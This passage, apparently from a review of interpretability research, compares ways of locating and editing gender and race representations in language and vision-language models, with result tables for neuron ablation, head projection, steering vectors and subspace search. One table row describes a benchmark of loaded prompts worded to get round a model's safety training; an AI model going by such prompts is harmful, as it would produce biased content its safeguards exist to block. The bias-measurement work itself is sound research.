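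Part of this overlap may come from how the prompts were built. Veloso and Schütze made the opposite-gender version of a prompt about a nurse by replacing the nurse with a factually male subject, much as Vig and colleagues had done. The "stereotype" circuit therefore has to carry factual gender as well. Replacing the nurse with a plumber would have been a cleaner test.

### What happens when the neurons go

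The neuron experiments in *GKnow* avoid this problem because they need no opposite-gender prompts. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that a feed-forward part computes. Veloso and Schütze scored each neuron by raising its value in steps from zero to its normal level and adding up the effect on the probability of the expected answer. They then took the neurons that scored highest for inferring gender from stereotyped words and either set them to zero or fixed them at their average values. The table shows how often the models still preferred the expected answer after an edit to 50 neurons.

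| Model and edit | Stereotyped prompts, before → after | Factual prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, set to zero | 78.8% → 52.5% | 100% → 89.6% |
| Llama, fixed at average | 78.8% → 68.8% | 100% → 98.9% |
| Olmo, fixed at average | 77.5% → 61.3% | 98.9% → 73.1% |

A lower figure is an improvement on stereotyped prompts, but on factual prompts it means the model has started to get people's gender wrong or to avoid stating it. In Olmo, the edit reduced factual gender predictions more than stereotyped ones. In Llama, holding the neurons at their average values reduced stereotyping by 10 points and lowered factual accuracy by only about one point, so the trade-off depends on both the model and the edit. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed almost nothing.

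The best evidence of entanglement comes from a further test on Llama, in which Veloso and Schütze zeroed only neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped prompts and not for factual ones. The model's preferences didn't change on any prompt, so the neurons that mattered were the ones shared by both kinds of prompt. For example, one neuron in layer 31 of Olmo lowers the scores of "she", "her" and "woman", and ranks among the most important for choosing a pronoun after names, nouns like "sister" and stereotyped words.

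A benchmark that covers only stereotypes would miss the damage to factual predictions. With 50 neurons zeroed, Llama chose the stereotyped ending in 60.6% of StereoSet's gender examples, down from 65.4%. The same change left it getting about one factual prompt in ten wrong, which StereoSet does not measure. Some of the apparent improvement also comes from the model becoming less likely to produce any pronoun where one belongs. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed five neurons in Olmo and looked at its ten most likely next words across the stereotyped prompts, the number of personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130 and the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

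However, two signals can share neurons and still lie along different directions. Suppose factual gender raises the values of two neurons equally, while stereotyped gender raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The two signals then lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Zeroing either neuron damages both signals, but projecting out (1, −1) removes stereotyped gender and leaves factual gender intact. *GKnow* shows that deleting neurons is a poor way to debias these models, but it doesn't rule out that projecting out a direction would work better.

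### When the text states the pronoun

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a task that tests pronoun fidelity, which means continuing to use the pronoun that a text has established for someone. In one example, the text introduces a technician as "they", mentions a customer as "she", and then leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. The correct answer is "they", but a model that repeats the latest pronoun writes "she", and one that relies on the stereotype writes "he". Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 83% to 51% when the text adds a sentence about a second person, although humans hardly ever make this mistake.

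The team searched six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters for a subspace behind each of the three answers. Their method learns a rotation of the residual stream at one layer and selects a subspace of the rotated coordinates. It then copies the activations in that subspace from the model's run on one text into its run on another. If the subspace carries the stereotype, for instance, the model should switch to the stereotypical pronoun for the first text. At the best layers, this produced the expected pronoun in 60% to 100% of cases.

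The recency subspace, for repeating the latest pronoun, was clearly distinct, but the subspaces for the stereotype and for the pronoun stated in the text overlapped. In OLMo-2 13B, for example, the stereotype and stated-pronoun subspaces scored 82% and 80% on one data set and 54% each on another, while the recency subspace scored 58% on the first and 73% on the second. This looks like another form of the same entanglement, because the two overlapping subspaces both link an occupation to a pronoun, whether the link comes from training or from the preceding sentence.

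The evidence on layers is less clear. All three subspaces worked best at layer 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. For OLMo-2 7B, the paper puts them at layers 14 to 16 in one place and at layers 0 to 8 in another, so the exact depths are unreliable.

Trinley and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that copy the stated pronoun. Zeroing 11 heads in OLMo-2 7B reduced accuracy from 80% to 16%, while zeroing 11 random heads had no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the 11 selected heads had no more effect than zeroing random ones. Repeating the latest pronoun usually depended on many heads, each with a small effect, but in Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing a single head that repeats the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Trinley and colleagues conclude that copying the stated pronoun competes with repeating the latest one.

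They also propose that a model uses the same heads for stereotypes as for stated pronouns. If so, switching off those heads to reduce stereotyping would also make the model misgender people whose pronouns were stated earlier in the text. But the head experiment didn't test stereotypes separately, so this claim rests mainly on the overlap between the subspaces. The experiment also used only 50 examples to measure each effect.

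### ROBIN: four directions from each of 20 heads

Zeroing a whole head removes everything it contributes, including information unrelated to gender. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, proposes a more selective method called ROBIN. It also edits much less of the model than the projections on BERT's whole layers did. It works as follows:

1. Swap every gendered pronoun in the WinoBias sentences for its opposite, which gives 1,584 matched pairs.
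2. For each head, calculate how sensitive the model's loss on the swapped pronouns is to the head's attention weights. Let G be the average size of this gradient and C the average of its square. After rescaling each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across heads, rank the heads by F = z(G) + z(C).
3. Take the 20 highest-ranked heads. For each, subtract its output at the pronouns in one version of a sentence from its output in the other, for up to 400 pairs, and find the four directions along which these differences are largest.
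4. While the model runs, project those four directions out of the head's output.

A head's output in BERT or GPT-2 has 64 coordinates, so the edit leaves 60 dimensions intact. Jahan chose four directions after trying one, two, four and eight in BERT, because the differences did not lie along a single direction. The paper doesn't report how much of the variation each direction explains, so this is only weak evidence that four dimensions are needed to represent gender in these heads.

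Bias is measured as the average difference, in percentage points, between the model's confidence in the two versions of a pair. The table compares ROBIN with zeroing the 20 heads that have the largest average gradient. Lower perplexity is better, but it is calculated differently for BERT and GPT-2, so perplexities are comparable only within each family.

| Model | WinoBias gap, original | Heads zeroed | ROBIN | Perplexity, original | Heads zeroed | ROBIN |
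|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN reduced the gap by 58% in BERT and 36% in GPT-2, and perplexity never rose by more than about 7%. Zeroing the heads reduced the gap further in the two smaller, distilled models, but it roughly doubled their perplexity or worse. Between 15 and 20 of the 20 selected heads were the same whichever ranking Jahan used, so most of the difference must come from the edit itself, and projection does less damage than zeroing.

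It is less clear whether ROBIN removes stereotypes. A model that gave "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 20% after every occupation would have a gap of 40 points, even though it treated nurses and engineers the same. The gap therefore combines occupational stereotypes with a general preference for one pronoun. The four directions also come from the difference between "he" and "she", which is factual gender. Jahan didn't test whether the edited models still write "she" after "sister", which is the obvious next test given what *GKnow* found.

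The StereoSet results are also discouraging. Jahan describes them as inconsistent across models and categories, and treats them as secondary because other researchers have questioned the benchmark's validity. But the overall score moved slightly away from the ideal of 50% in all four models, for example from 60.2% to 61.7% in GPT-2. StereoSet covers race, religion and professions as well as gender, so there was little reason to expect ROBIN to improve most of it.

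A more basic problem, which Jahan acknowledges, is that the same WinoBias data was used to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result. The improvement may therefore be partly specific to those sentences. Jahan also didn't compare the result with projecting four random directions out of each head, so it is unclear how much of the reduction depends on the particular directions removed.

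### Why deleting a few neurons may change nothing

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, trained a small neural network to distinguish stereotyped StereoSet sentences from their anti-stereotyped counterparts using the outputs of all of a model's attention heads. It was about 73% accurate for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Removing roughly the most informative 5% of neurons (here, the coordinates of the heads' outputs) reduced its accuracy to chance. But zeroing the high-impact neurons inside the models hardly changed their preference for stereotyped sentences, which fell from 58.2% to 57.7% in Llama and from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2.

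D'Souza's explanation is redundancy. Suppose the stereotype lies along v = (1, 1, 0, 0) and the residual stream holds x = (1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3). The signal's strength is (x·v)/(v·v) = (1.3 + 0.7)/2 = 1. If the selected neurons contributed (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), zeroing them leaves (0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3), with a signal of 0.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from other neurons and the word embeddings, and later layers can still use it.

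Another possible explanation is that D'Souza's classifier learned which words tend to appear in stereotypes, such as "dirty" as opposed to "clean", without detecting any link between those words and a group. A classifier that saw only GPT-2's initial word embeddings, before any layer had combined the words, was also 73% accurate, and it could have worked this way. The neurons that helped D'Souza's classifier may therefore have had little to do with the model's own preferences. Veloso and Schütze instead selected neurons by their effect on the model's answers, and zeroing just 50 of them changed those answers considerably.

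If D'Souza is right about redundancy, the residual stream is a better place to intervene than individual neurons. In the example, projecting v out of x removes the whole signal at that layer, regardless of which neurons produced it. Later layers could still add it back.

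## Gender vectors in the residual stream of recent models

The usual methods for finding a gender direction to edit in the residual stream need examples that someone has labelled by gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, take the labels from the model's own predictions instead. They tested eight open models with roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B. These are much closer to current chatbots than BERT is, though still small. They assume that one gender direction per model is enough and don't test whether a second would add anything.

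### Labels from the model's own predictions

Each prompt asks which gender a sentence describes and then starts the answer, for example with "The gender described is". The sentences come from a collection ChatGPT wrote about people with stereotypically male or female traits. Most also state the person's gender outright, so the team replaced the gendered words with neutral ones in half of the collection.

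For each prompt x, the team adds up the probabilities that the model gives to female words ("female", "she", "woman" and so on) as the next token, and subtracts the total for male words:

s(x) = P(female words) − P(male words)

Prompts with a score above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest count as neutral. At each layer, the female group then gets a weighted average:

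u = Σ s(x)(h(x) − h₀) / Σ s(x)

Here h(x) is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and h₀ is the average hidden state of the neutral prompts. The average for the male group is computed the same way. The gender vector v is the difference between the two averages after scaling each to length 1.

The main change from the difference of group means is the weighting. A prompt with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1, whereas an ordinary mean counts them equally. The exact cut-off matters little, since moving it anywhere between 0.01 and 0.3 changed the final results by less than 0.05 on the bias scale described below. No one has to label sentences, but the researchers still choose the question and the lists of female and male words.

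### Choosing a layer and setting the component

This gives one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, Cyberey and colleagues check whether h·v has the same sign as the score s on new prompts. Each prompt where the signs differ adds s² to the error, so a mistake adds 0.64 when the score is 0.8 and 0.01 when it is 0.1. They pick the layer with the lowest average error, leaving out the 5% of layers closest to the output.

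They then edit every token's hidden state at that layer:

h′ = h − (h·g)g + λg

where g is v scaled to length 1. This sets the component along g to λ, whatever it was before. With λ = 0 it is the same as projecting out. A positive λ makes the output more female and a negative one makes it more male. Texts about women and men therefore end up at the same value, which ordinary steering doesn't achieve.

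Zeroing a component can disrupt a model, as it did with Gemma-3. The rule for choosing a layer gives some protection against this, although the paper doesn't discuss it. At a layer with low error, female prompts mostly lie on one side of zero and male prompts on the other, so projecting out the component is close to midpoint editing.

The bias score in the table is the root mean square of s over 1,600 new prompts. The correlation is between h·v and s before the edit. Layers are numbered from zero, with the model's total number of layers in brackets.

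| Model | Layer chosen | Correlation | Bias before | After, difference of means | After, weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 19 (24) | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 (32) | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27 (32) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 (32) | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 27 (36) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 37 (40) | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
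| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 37 (40) | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | 37 (40) | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In each of the eight models, one direction closely tracked the model's gender predictions, and removing it reduced those predictions. The weighted vector did much better than the difference of means in Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and performed about the same in Qwen-1.8B, Ministral-8B and Granite-3.1-8B.

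Cyberey and colleagues say that a higher correlation goes with a larger reduction in bias, but the table supports this only loosely. The correlation is 0.98 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, yet the edit only halved the bias score in Llama and nearly eliminated it in Mistral. A direction that tracks a model's predictions almost perfectly may therefore carry only part of what produces them.

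### Is it bias that the vector removes?

When a sentence contains "she", the answer "female" is correct but still raises the bias score. Mistral-Nemo-12B's score of 0.02 therefore means that it hardly favoured either answer, even for sentences that state the gender. The team defines gender bias as any difference in predictions that comes from the model's notions of femininity and masculinity, whether or not it does harm. The edit works well by that definition, but this is mostly evidence that the vector controls the model's output about gender. It is weaker evidence on whether stereotypes can be removed separately.

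Tests on other tasks address that question more directly. In one, the model fills in a missing pronoun in sentences such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job." After the team projected out the gender vector, Qwen-1.8B gave neutral pronouns the highest average probability over 1,200 sentences and gave male and female pronouns similar, lower probabilities. The team had derived the vector from questions about the gender of a described person, so its effect on pronouns shows that it carries over to a task with a different format.

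In the other task, the model predicts the job of a person with a given first name in a setting such as a hospital or the technology industry. Before the edit, the largest differences between women's and men's names were for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare, and "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology. The edit substantially narrowed the gaps for most common job titles. It also made Qwen-1.8B more likely to call men "healthcare professional". Female names had positive components along the vector, male names had negative ones, and gender-neutral names were closest to zero, even though the name was the only gender cue in the prompt.

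The team also printed sample descriptions by Qwen-1.8B. Asked to describe a woman named Tiffany, the unedited model wrote about a devoted mother who volunteers. With λ = 0, it described Tiffany as a muscular athlete but still called her "she". With λ = −20, Tiffany became "a tall, athletic man", and with λ = 30, a man named Robert became a woman who works in fashion marketing. Values of λ far from 0 thus change factual gender along with the stereotype, as Dunefsky and Cohan had found in GPT-Neo. The λ = 0 sample is more encouraging because it keeps the pronoun and drops the domestic details, but it is only one passage, and the model samples its words at random.

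The paper reports no comparison with random directions and no test of general ability after the edit, so we can't tell whether the edit harms the model's other abilities. General damage is unlikely to explain the results, though, because pronouns change smoothly with λ, and damage would not make them more female in one direction and more male in the other.

### Vectors for biased answers

The next two methods find a direction by contrasting biased with unbiased answers to the same question, rather than women with men.

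In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built eight such vectors for Mistral 7B, one each for age, appearance, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and socioeconomic status. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In half of BBQ, the text doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is that one can't tell. For example, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old had a meeting scheduled, and the question is who forgot about it. In the other half, the text gives enough information to answer.

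For each vector, the team wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the letter of the answer, which was the less stereotypical choice in one prompt and the more stereotypical choice in the other. The vector is the first principal component of the differences between the last hidden states of the two prompts in each pair. The team then added a multiple of the vector to the hidden states at layers 13 and 14 of the model's 32. A multiple of 1.6 worked best on average on held-out questions.

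Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, computed a single vector from 110 pairs of this kind, ten from each of BBQ's nine categories and its two combined ones. A linear probe first estimates from the last token's hidden state whether the model is about to give a biased answer. The method adds the vector only if the estimated probability of an unbiased answer is below 50%. They tested the method on six Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

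Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ rose from 71.0% to 90.2% when the team steered only on the probe's signal, but fell to 62.2% when they steered every time.

### Why the gains shrink on other benchmarks

The table gives average changes in percentage points, except for StereoSet, where they are points on a 100-point scale. The FairSteer figures are averages over the six models, prompted without worked examples.

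| Benchmark | What the model does | Shifting Perspectives | FairSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Answers a question, often with "can't tell" as the right answer | +12.8 | +18.0 |
| UNQOVER | Answers questions that the text leaves open | – | +20.7 |
| CLEAR-Bias | Answers or completes a loaded prompt worded to get round its safety training | +8.3 | – |
| StereoSet | Assigns probabilities to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped text | +1.1 | – |
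| CrowS-Pairs | Assigns probabilities to two versions of a sentence | – | +1.0 |

(For CrowS-Pairs, the gain is the fall in the model's preference for the stereotyped version, from an average of 69.6% to 68.5%.)

Distance from the training data doesn't fully explain this pattern. FairSteer gained as much on UNQOVER, which it had not trained on, as on BBQ. In *Shifting Perspectives*, the average over all eight vectors is a little misleading, because age alone gained 26.8 points on BBQ and only gender, race and religion were tested on StereoSet. For these three, the average gain was 9.9 points on BBQ, 9.1 on CLEAR-Bias and 1.1 on StereoSet. For gender alone, the gain was larger on CLEAR-Bias (61.9% to 77.6%) than on BBQ (53.0% to 67.0%). So most of the shrinkage comes when the task changes from answering questions to assigning probabilities to sentences.

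A likely explanation is that these vectors partly encode a willingness to answer "can't tell". That is the unbiased answer to an ambiguous BBQ question, so the two prompts in a pair differ partly in whether the answer picks a person or declines to. Steering along these vectors would help on any benchmark that rewards declining. It would have little effect on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs scores, because the model can't decline there and only the probabilities of ordinary sentences count.

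FairSteer's results without the probe fit this explanation. A model that always answered "can't tell" would get about half of BBQ right and show no bias on the ambiguous questions. When Li and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B on every question, its bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 13.6 to 0.7 and its accuracy also fell, which moved it closer to such a model. A single vector pooled over all the categories also raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy in every category. This fits too, because there is no reason to expect a vector that represented gender to help with questions about age or religion.

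The CLEAR-Bias results are some evidence against the idea that the vectors only make a model more likely to choose "can't tell." One CLEAR-Bias question asks whether a heterosexual or a homosexual couple made wedding guests uncomfortable, and the two couples are the only answers offered. A habit of choosing "can't tell" from a list would not help there, although an outright refusal might count as non-stereotypical. Comparing the eight vectors of *Shifting Perspectives* with one another would be a simple check, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. If the vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, they would probably represent caution rather than eight separate biases.

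The BBQ figures for FairSteer are probably too high as well. Li and colleagues took the probe's training examples from a pool that included 58,492 BBQ questions, and report testing on a BBQ set of the same size. Unless they held some questions back, the probe was trained on most of the test questions. UNQOVER does not have this problem, and the gains there suggest that the method does more than recognise questions from its training data.

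The two methods also differ in how much they lower accuracy on exam and science questions. Siddique and colleagues found that steering lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 50.7% to 46.8%, while asking the model to be fair lowered it to 34.4% and fine-tuning on the same BBQ data lowered it to 27.3%. FairSteer lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 0.4 points and accuracy on two sets of science questions by at most 0.2, because its probe rarely triggers the edit on such questions. The religion vector, however, worsened the StereoSet score from 87.6 to 83.5.

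### Removing gender from images

Vision-language models process images as well as text. They split an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, which passes through the same layers as the words. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied four such models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They generated pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with the face hidden and no visible sign of gender, and asked the models to guess whether each person was male or female.

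The predictions leaned heavily male. All four models labeled every firefighter male, along with 88% to 97% of hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Nurses were an exception. Qwen2-VL labeled 67% of them female, Qwen2.5-VL 65%, InternVL2.5 53% and LLaVA 42%, while 87% of American nurses are women.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then showed that the models use a gender direction in the image tokens at a middle layer. Projecting it out lowered the share of "female" guesses. When they added a female direction taken from images at the same depth, a model that had defaulted to "male" switched to "female", while a matched random vector had no such effect.

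Removing gender makes the answers more male instead of more balanced, probably because the models default to "male" when they have no evidence. As an invented example, suppose that a model answers "female" when a total is above zero, and that the total is a fixed default of −1 plus evidence from the image. A nurse's picture adds 1.5, giving 0.5 and the answer "female". A firefighter's picture adds −2, giving −3 and the answer "male". Removing the evidence leaves −1 and the answer "male" in both cases, so the edit can turn "female" into "male" but never the reverse.

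Such an edit is also probably incomplete. It changes only the image tokens, and by the middle layers attention may already have copied some gender information to the words of the question. Indirect cues may also lie along other directions. In a separate experiment, changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female association of the image tokens, and a direction that separates visibly male from visibly female people might not capture that cue.

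This result calls for caution in removing the gender direction to debias a model. Nurse was one of the few occupations for which some of the models gave mostly "female" answers, and removing the direction moves those answers further from the gender split of the real workforce. The edit equalises the image's contribution but doesn't change the model's default answer.

### Where gender is readable and where edits work

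Gender is often readable long before the layer at which researchers intervene. In one of the vision-language models, a linear probe on the image tokens told visibly male from visibly female people with 97% accuracy at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. What happens later in the network depends on the input. For pictures of florists and hairdressers, the tokens' female association peaked in the middle layers and collapsed near the output, in some cases becoming male. When the team typed in the occupations as words instead, the female association grew stronger in the late layers. (These trajectories come from comparing image tokens with the model's vectors for gendered words, and the team hasn't tested how much they depend on that method.)

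Some gender information hardly affects the output. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles, one with more and one with fewer of the features that linguists have found more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". Four models tended to answer the first style in simpler and less formal language. Signing the request with a woman's or a man's name made no difference.

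Van Koevering and Field then found that Llama-3.2-3B encodes these features of style in early layers, in nearly the same places as the gender of the names. They suggest that the model may treat style as a proxy for gender. That is possible, but if the model adjusted its answers to the writer's gender, the names should have had some effect too, and they had none. A simpler reading is that the model responds to style itself, which can still disadvantage women who write that way.

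The names in Cyberey and colleagues' job question did affect the output, perhaps because the question is about the named person, whereas a signature has little bearing on how to write an email. Whether a model uses a name's gender therefore seems to depend on the task.

| Study | What researchers read | Where it was readable | Where they edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberey and colleagues | The model's answer about gender, at the last token | Increasingly towards the output | One layer in the last quarter or so |
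| Siddique and colleagues | Biased or unbiased answer | From layer 13 or 14 of 32 | Layers 13 and 14 |
| Li and colleagues | Biased or unbiased answer | Best in the middle, still above 87% at the last layer | One layer from 13 to 15 |
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Visible gender, in image tokens | Layer 4 and layer 16 | A middle layer |
| Van Koevering and Field | Writing style and names | Early layers | No edit |

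Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things at different tokens. A name or picture introduces gender information at its own tokens, so a probe there can find it in early layers. At the last token of a question, the model has to gather that information through attention and turn it into an answer, which happens in later layers. The late layers in Cyberey and colleagues' results also partly reflect their selection rule, which favors agreement with the model's final answer. In all three 40-layer models, the rule chose layer 37, the last layer it allows. A vector this close to the output may largely be the direction that separates the word "female" from the word "male".

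The best layer can depend as much on the task as on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cyberey and colleagues' rule selected layer 25, whereas Trinley and colleagues' pronoun subspaces worked best at layer 8.

High probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where an edit will work. In FairSteer, the probes stayed accurate through the last layer, but steering worked best at layers 13 to 15. By the last layer, the model's answer is largely fixed, so a probe can read it easily, but no later layers remain to process an edit. The two did match in *Shifting Perspectives*, where accuracy on BBQ rose at the same layer at which biased and unbiased answers became separable. Li and colleagues chose their layer by steering at each one and measuring the answers, which is slower than training probes but measures the effect of steering directly.

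## Race subspaces in simulated admissions and hiring

Researchers designed most of the methods so far for gender, and those who also tried them on race had little success. Nguyen and Tan (2025) focused on race in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They asked two small models for yes-or-no decisions about invented applicants, whose names were the only clue to their race. They then searched the hidden state for subspaces through which a name affects the decision. Editing these subspaces made one of the models considerably fairer, but the subspaces had hundreds of dimensions, and editing them often stopped working when the prompt changed.

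### Applicants with random qualifications

In the admissions task, the model reads an applicant's name, grade average, number of student clubs and number of strong recommendation letters, and decides whether one of 20 American universities should admit the applicant. In the hiring task, it reads a name, years of experience, highest degree and number of referrals, and decides whether to hire the applicant for one of 40 jobs, from cashier to dentist. Nguyen and Tan drew the qualifications at random, so an applicant's qualifications are unrelated to race.

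Each of four groups has 100 names, such as Molly and Scott for White applicants, Latoya and Tyrone for Black, Beatriz and Diego for Latino, and Mei and Haruto for Asian. The first three lists come from an earlier study of hiring bias. GPT-4 generated the Asian list, which mixes single names with two-part ones like "Li Wei", so the form of the names could explain some of the differences for that group.

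The models were Google's Gemma 2B, with 18 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with 28 layers and hidden states of 3,072 numbers. In relative terms, Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, and Llama hired 60% more Asian than White applicants. These gaps were about 15 and more than 25 percentage points, respectively, and they were 12 and 33 points in the sample that Nguyen and Tan used to test debiasing. Gemma favoured White applicants in both tasks, while Llama hired them least often. These results don't show how biased the models usually are, because Nguyen and Tan deliberately looked for prompts that produced racial differences and used different prompts for the two models.

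### What the BiasScore counts

For each profile of qualifications, Nguyen and Tan recorded the model's decision for each of the four races as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The BiasScore is the standard deviation of these four numbers, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma's average in admissions was 13.54, so the decision depended on the name for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

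A BiasScore means little without the acceptance rates, because it doesn't show which group benefits. A model that reacted to individual names at random could accept all four groups equally often and still have a high score, while a model that gives everyone the same answer scores zero. When Nguyen and Tan tried to debias the models with instructions, telling Gemma to disregard affirmative action brought its score to zero, but only because it then rejected every applicant. Llama accepted nearly everyone under most of the instructions. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score to 19.60 in admissions, and from 8.55 to 20.34 in hiring.

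### Distributed alignment search

To find a race subspace, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, had introduced. Unlike a linear probe, this method looks for a subspace that changes the model's answer in the right way when one copies its contents from one input to another. For race, it works as follows:

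1. Take two applicants with different names and qualifications, a target and a source. In one of the paper's examples, the target is Scott, who has a grade average of 3.46, and the source is Deandre, who has 1.61.
2. Give the model the target's prompt with only the name changed. Gemma admitted Scott, but rejected "Deandre" with Scott's record. This second answer is the one to reproduce.
3. Run the model on the two original prompts and take their hidden states, h₁ for the target and h₂ for the source, at the same layer and token.
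4. Replace the part of h₁ that lies inside a candidate subspace with the same part of h₂, and let the later layers finish the computation. If P is the projection onto the subspace, the new hidden state is h′ = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁).
5. Compare the answer with the one from step 2, adjust the subspace by gradient descent to bring the two closer, and repeat with other pairs.

Because the qualifications differ, a subspace that also carried over the source's grades would often give the wrong answer, which stops the search from simply copying everything. But the method finds whatever a name contributes to the decision, which may include more than race. Another of the paper's pairs swaps Gustavo for Mei, which also changes gender, and names can suggest age or social class too.

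Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of test pairs for which swapping the subspace gives the same answer as swapping the name. Nguyen and Tan balanced the pairs so that guessing would score about 50%.

They ran a separate search at every layer, for tokens around the name and at the end of the prompt. At the prompt's final token, Gemma's IIA in admissions started near chance, reached only about 54% by layer 5, and rose to 85% at layer 10. In hiring it peaked at 84% at layer 12. At the last token of the name it never exceeded 66%. Llama's best IIA, also at the prompt's final token, was 72% to 74% in layers 24 and 25.

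A rise in the middle layers is normal for the final token, as the work on gender showed. The weaker result at the name is probably misleading because names vary in token count, so the same position in two prompts can hold different parts of a name, or no name at all.

### Does race need 500 dimensions?

The subspaces that worked best for debiasing had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072, or about a quarter and a third of the whole space. By comparison, three directions are always enough to equalise the means of four groups. The experiment doesn't show that race needs hundreds of dimensions, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. If it did, its representation would be very different from the gender directions in earlier models.

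The search may have needed a large subspace partly because training was short. Nguyen and Tan report that smaller subspaces debiased better, because they disturbed less of the other information, but needed more training examples. Each search made one pass through roughly 2,000 pairs in batches of 32, or about 63 updates. A random 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's hidden state contains on average 24% of the squared length of any given direction, compared with 0.05% for a random single direction. If the search started from a random subspace, as such searches usually do, a large subspace would have contained a good part of the signal from the start, while a small one would have had to find almost all of it.

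The task itself may also need only one dimension. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model adds a score for qualifications to a bonus for the name and says yes if the total is above zero. Swapping only the bonus would then give the same answers as swapping the names. If the bonus lies along one direction at the final token, that direction is enough for an IIA of 100%, even though it can't distinguish two races with the same average bonus. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) similarly proved that if the same direction determines the output for every pair, then to a first approximation no larger subspace can have a greater effect than the best single direction.

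The usual way to find how many dimensions a subspace needs is to repeat the search at different sizes. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tried 2 to 32 dimensions on a model solving algebra puzzles and found that 16 gave 99.9% accuracy. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studied arithmetic, chose 22 dimensions, the smallest number that kept at least 90% of the accuracy reached with 32. Nguyen and Tan don't report accuracy by size, so their 500 dimensions are best read as an upper limit on the number needed.

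*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of the search that learns the subspace's size during training. In Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, each variable it found took up 5% to 10% of the hidden state, or about 200 to 400 dimensions. The best-fitting variables recorded only whether a price was above or below a limit, which could in principle need only one dimension, so a learned size can be much larger than the minimum.

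### Averaging, projecting out and a score of zero

Nguyen and Tan then edited the final token's hidden state in two ways, at the layer with the highest IIA. Race averaging replaces the part inside the race subspace with its average over applicants of all races, which extends midpoint editing to many directions and four groups. Race projection removes that part. For comparison, they averaged the whole hidden state over a batch of applicants and projected out a random 500-dimensional subspace. The table shows the results for Gemma.

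| Task and edit | BiasScore | Asian, % accepted | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | 58.00 | 49.75 | 51.75 | 62.00 |
| Race averaging | 5.75 | 59.50 | 62.75 | 61.75 | 57.50 |
| Race projection | 2.60 | 61.25 | 63.75 | 64.50 | 62.25 |
| Whole state averaged | 11.94 | 56.50 | 48.00 | 52.50 | 61.25 |
| Random projection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
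| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | 63.75 | 62.00 | 62.25 | 69.50 |
| Race averaging | 5.31 | 66.00 | 67.50 | 67.25 | 66.00 |
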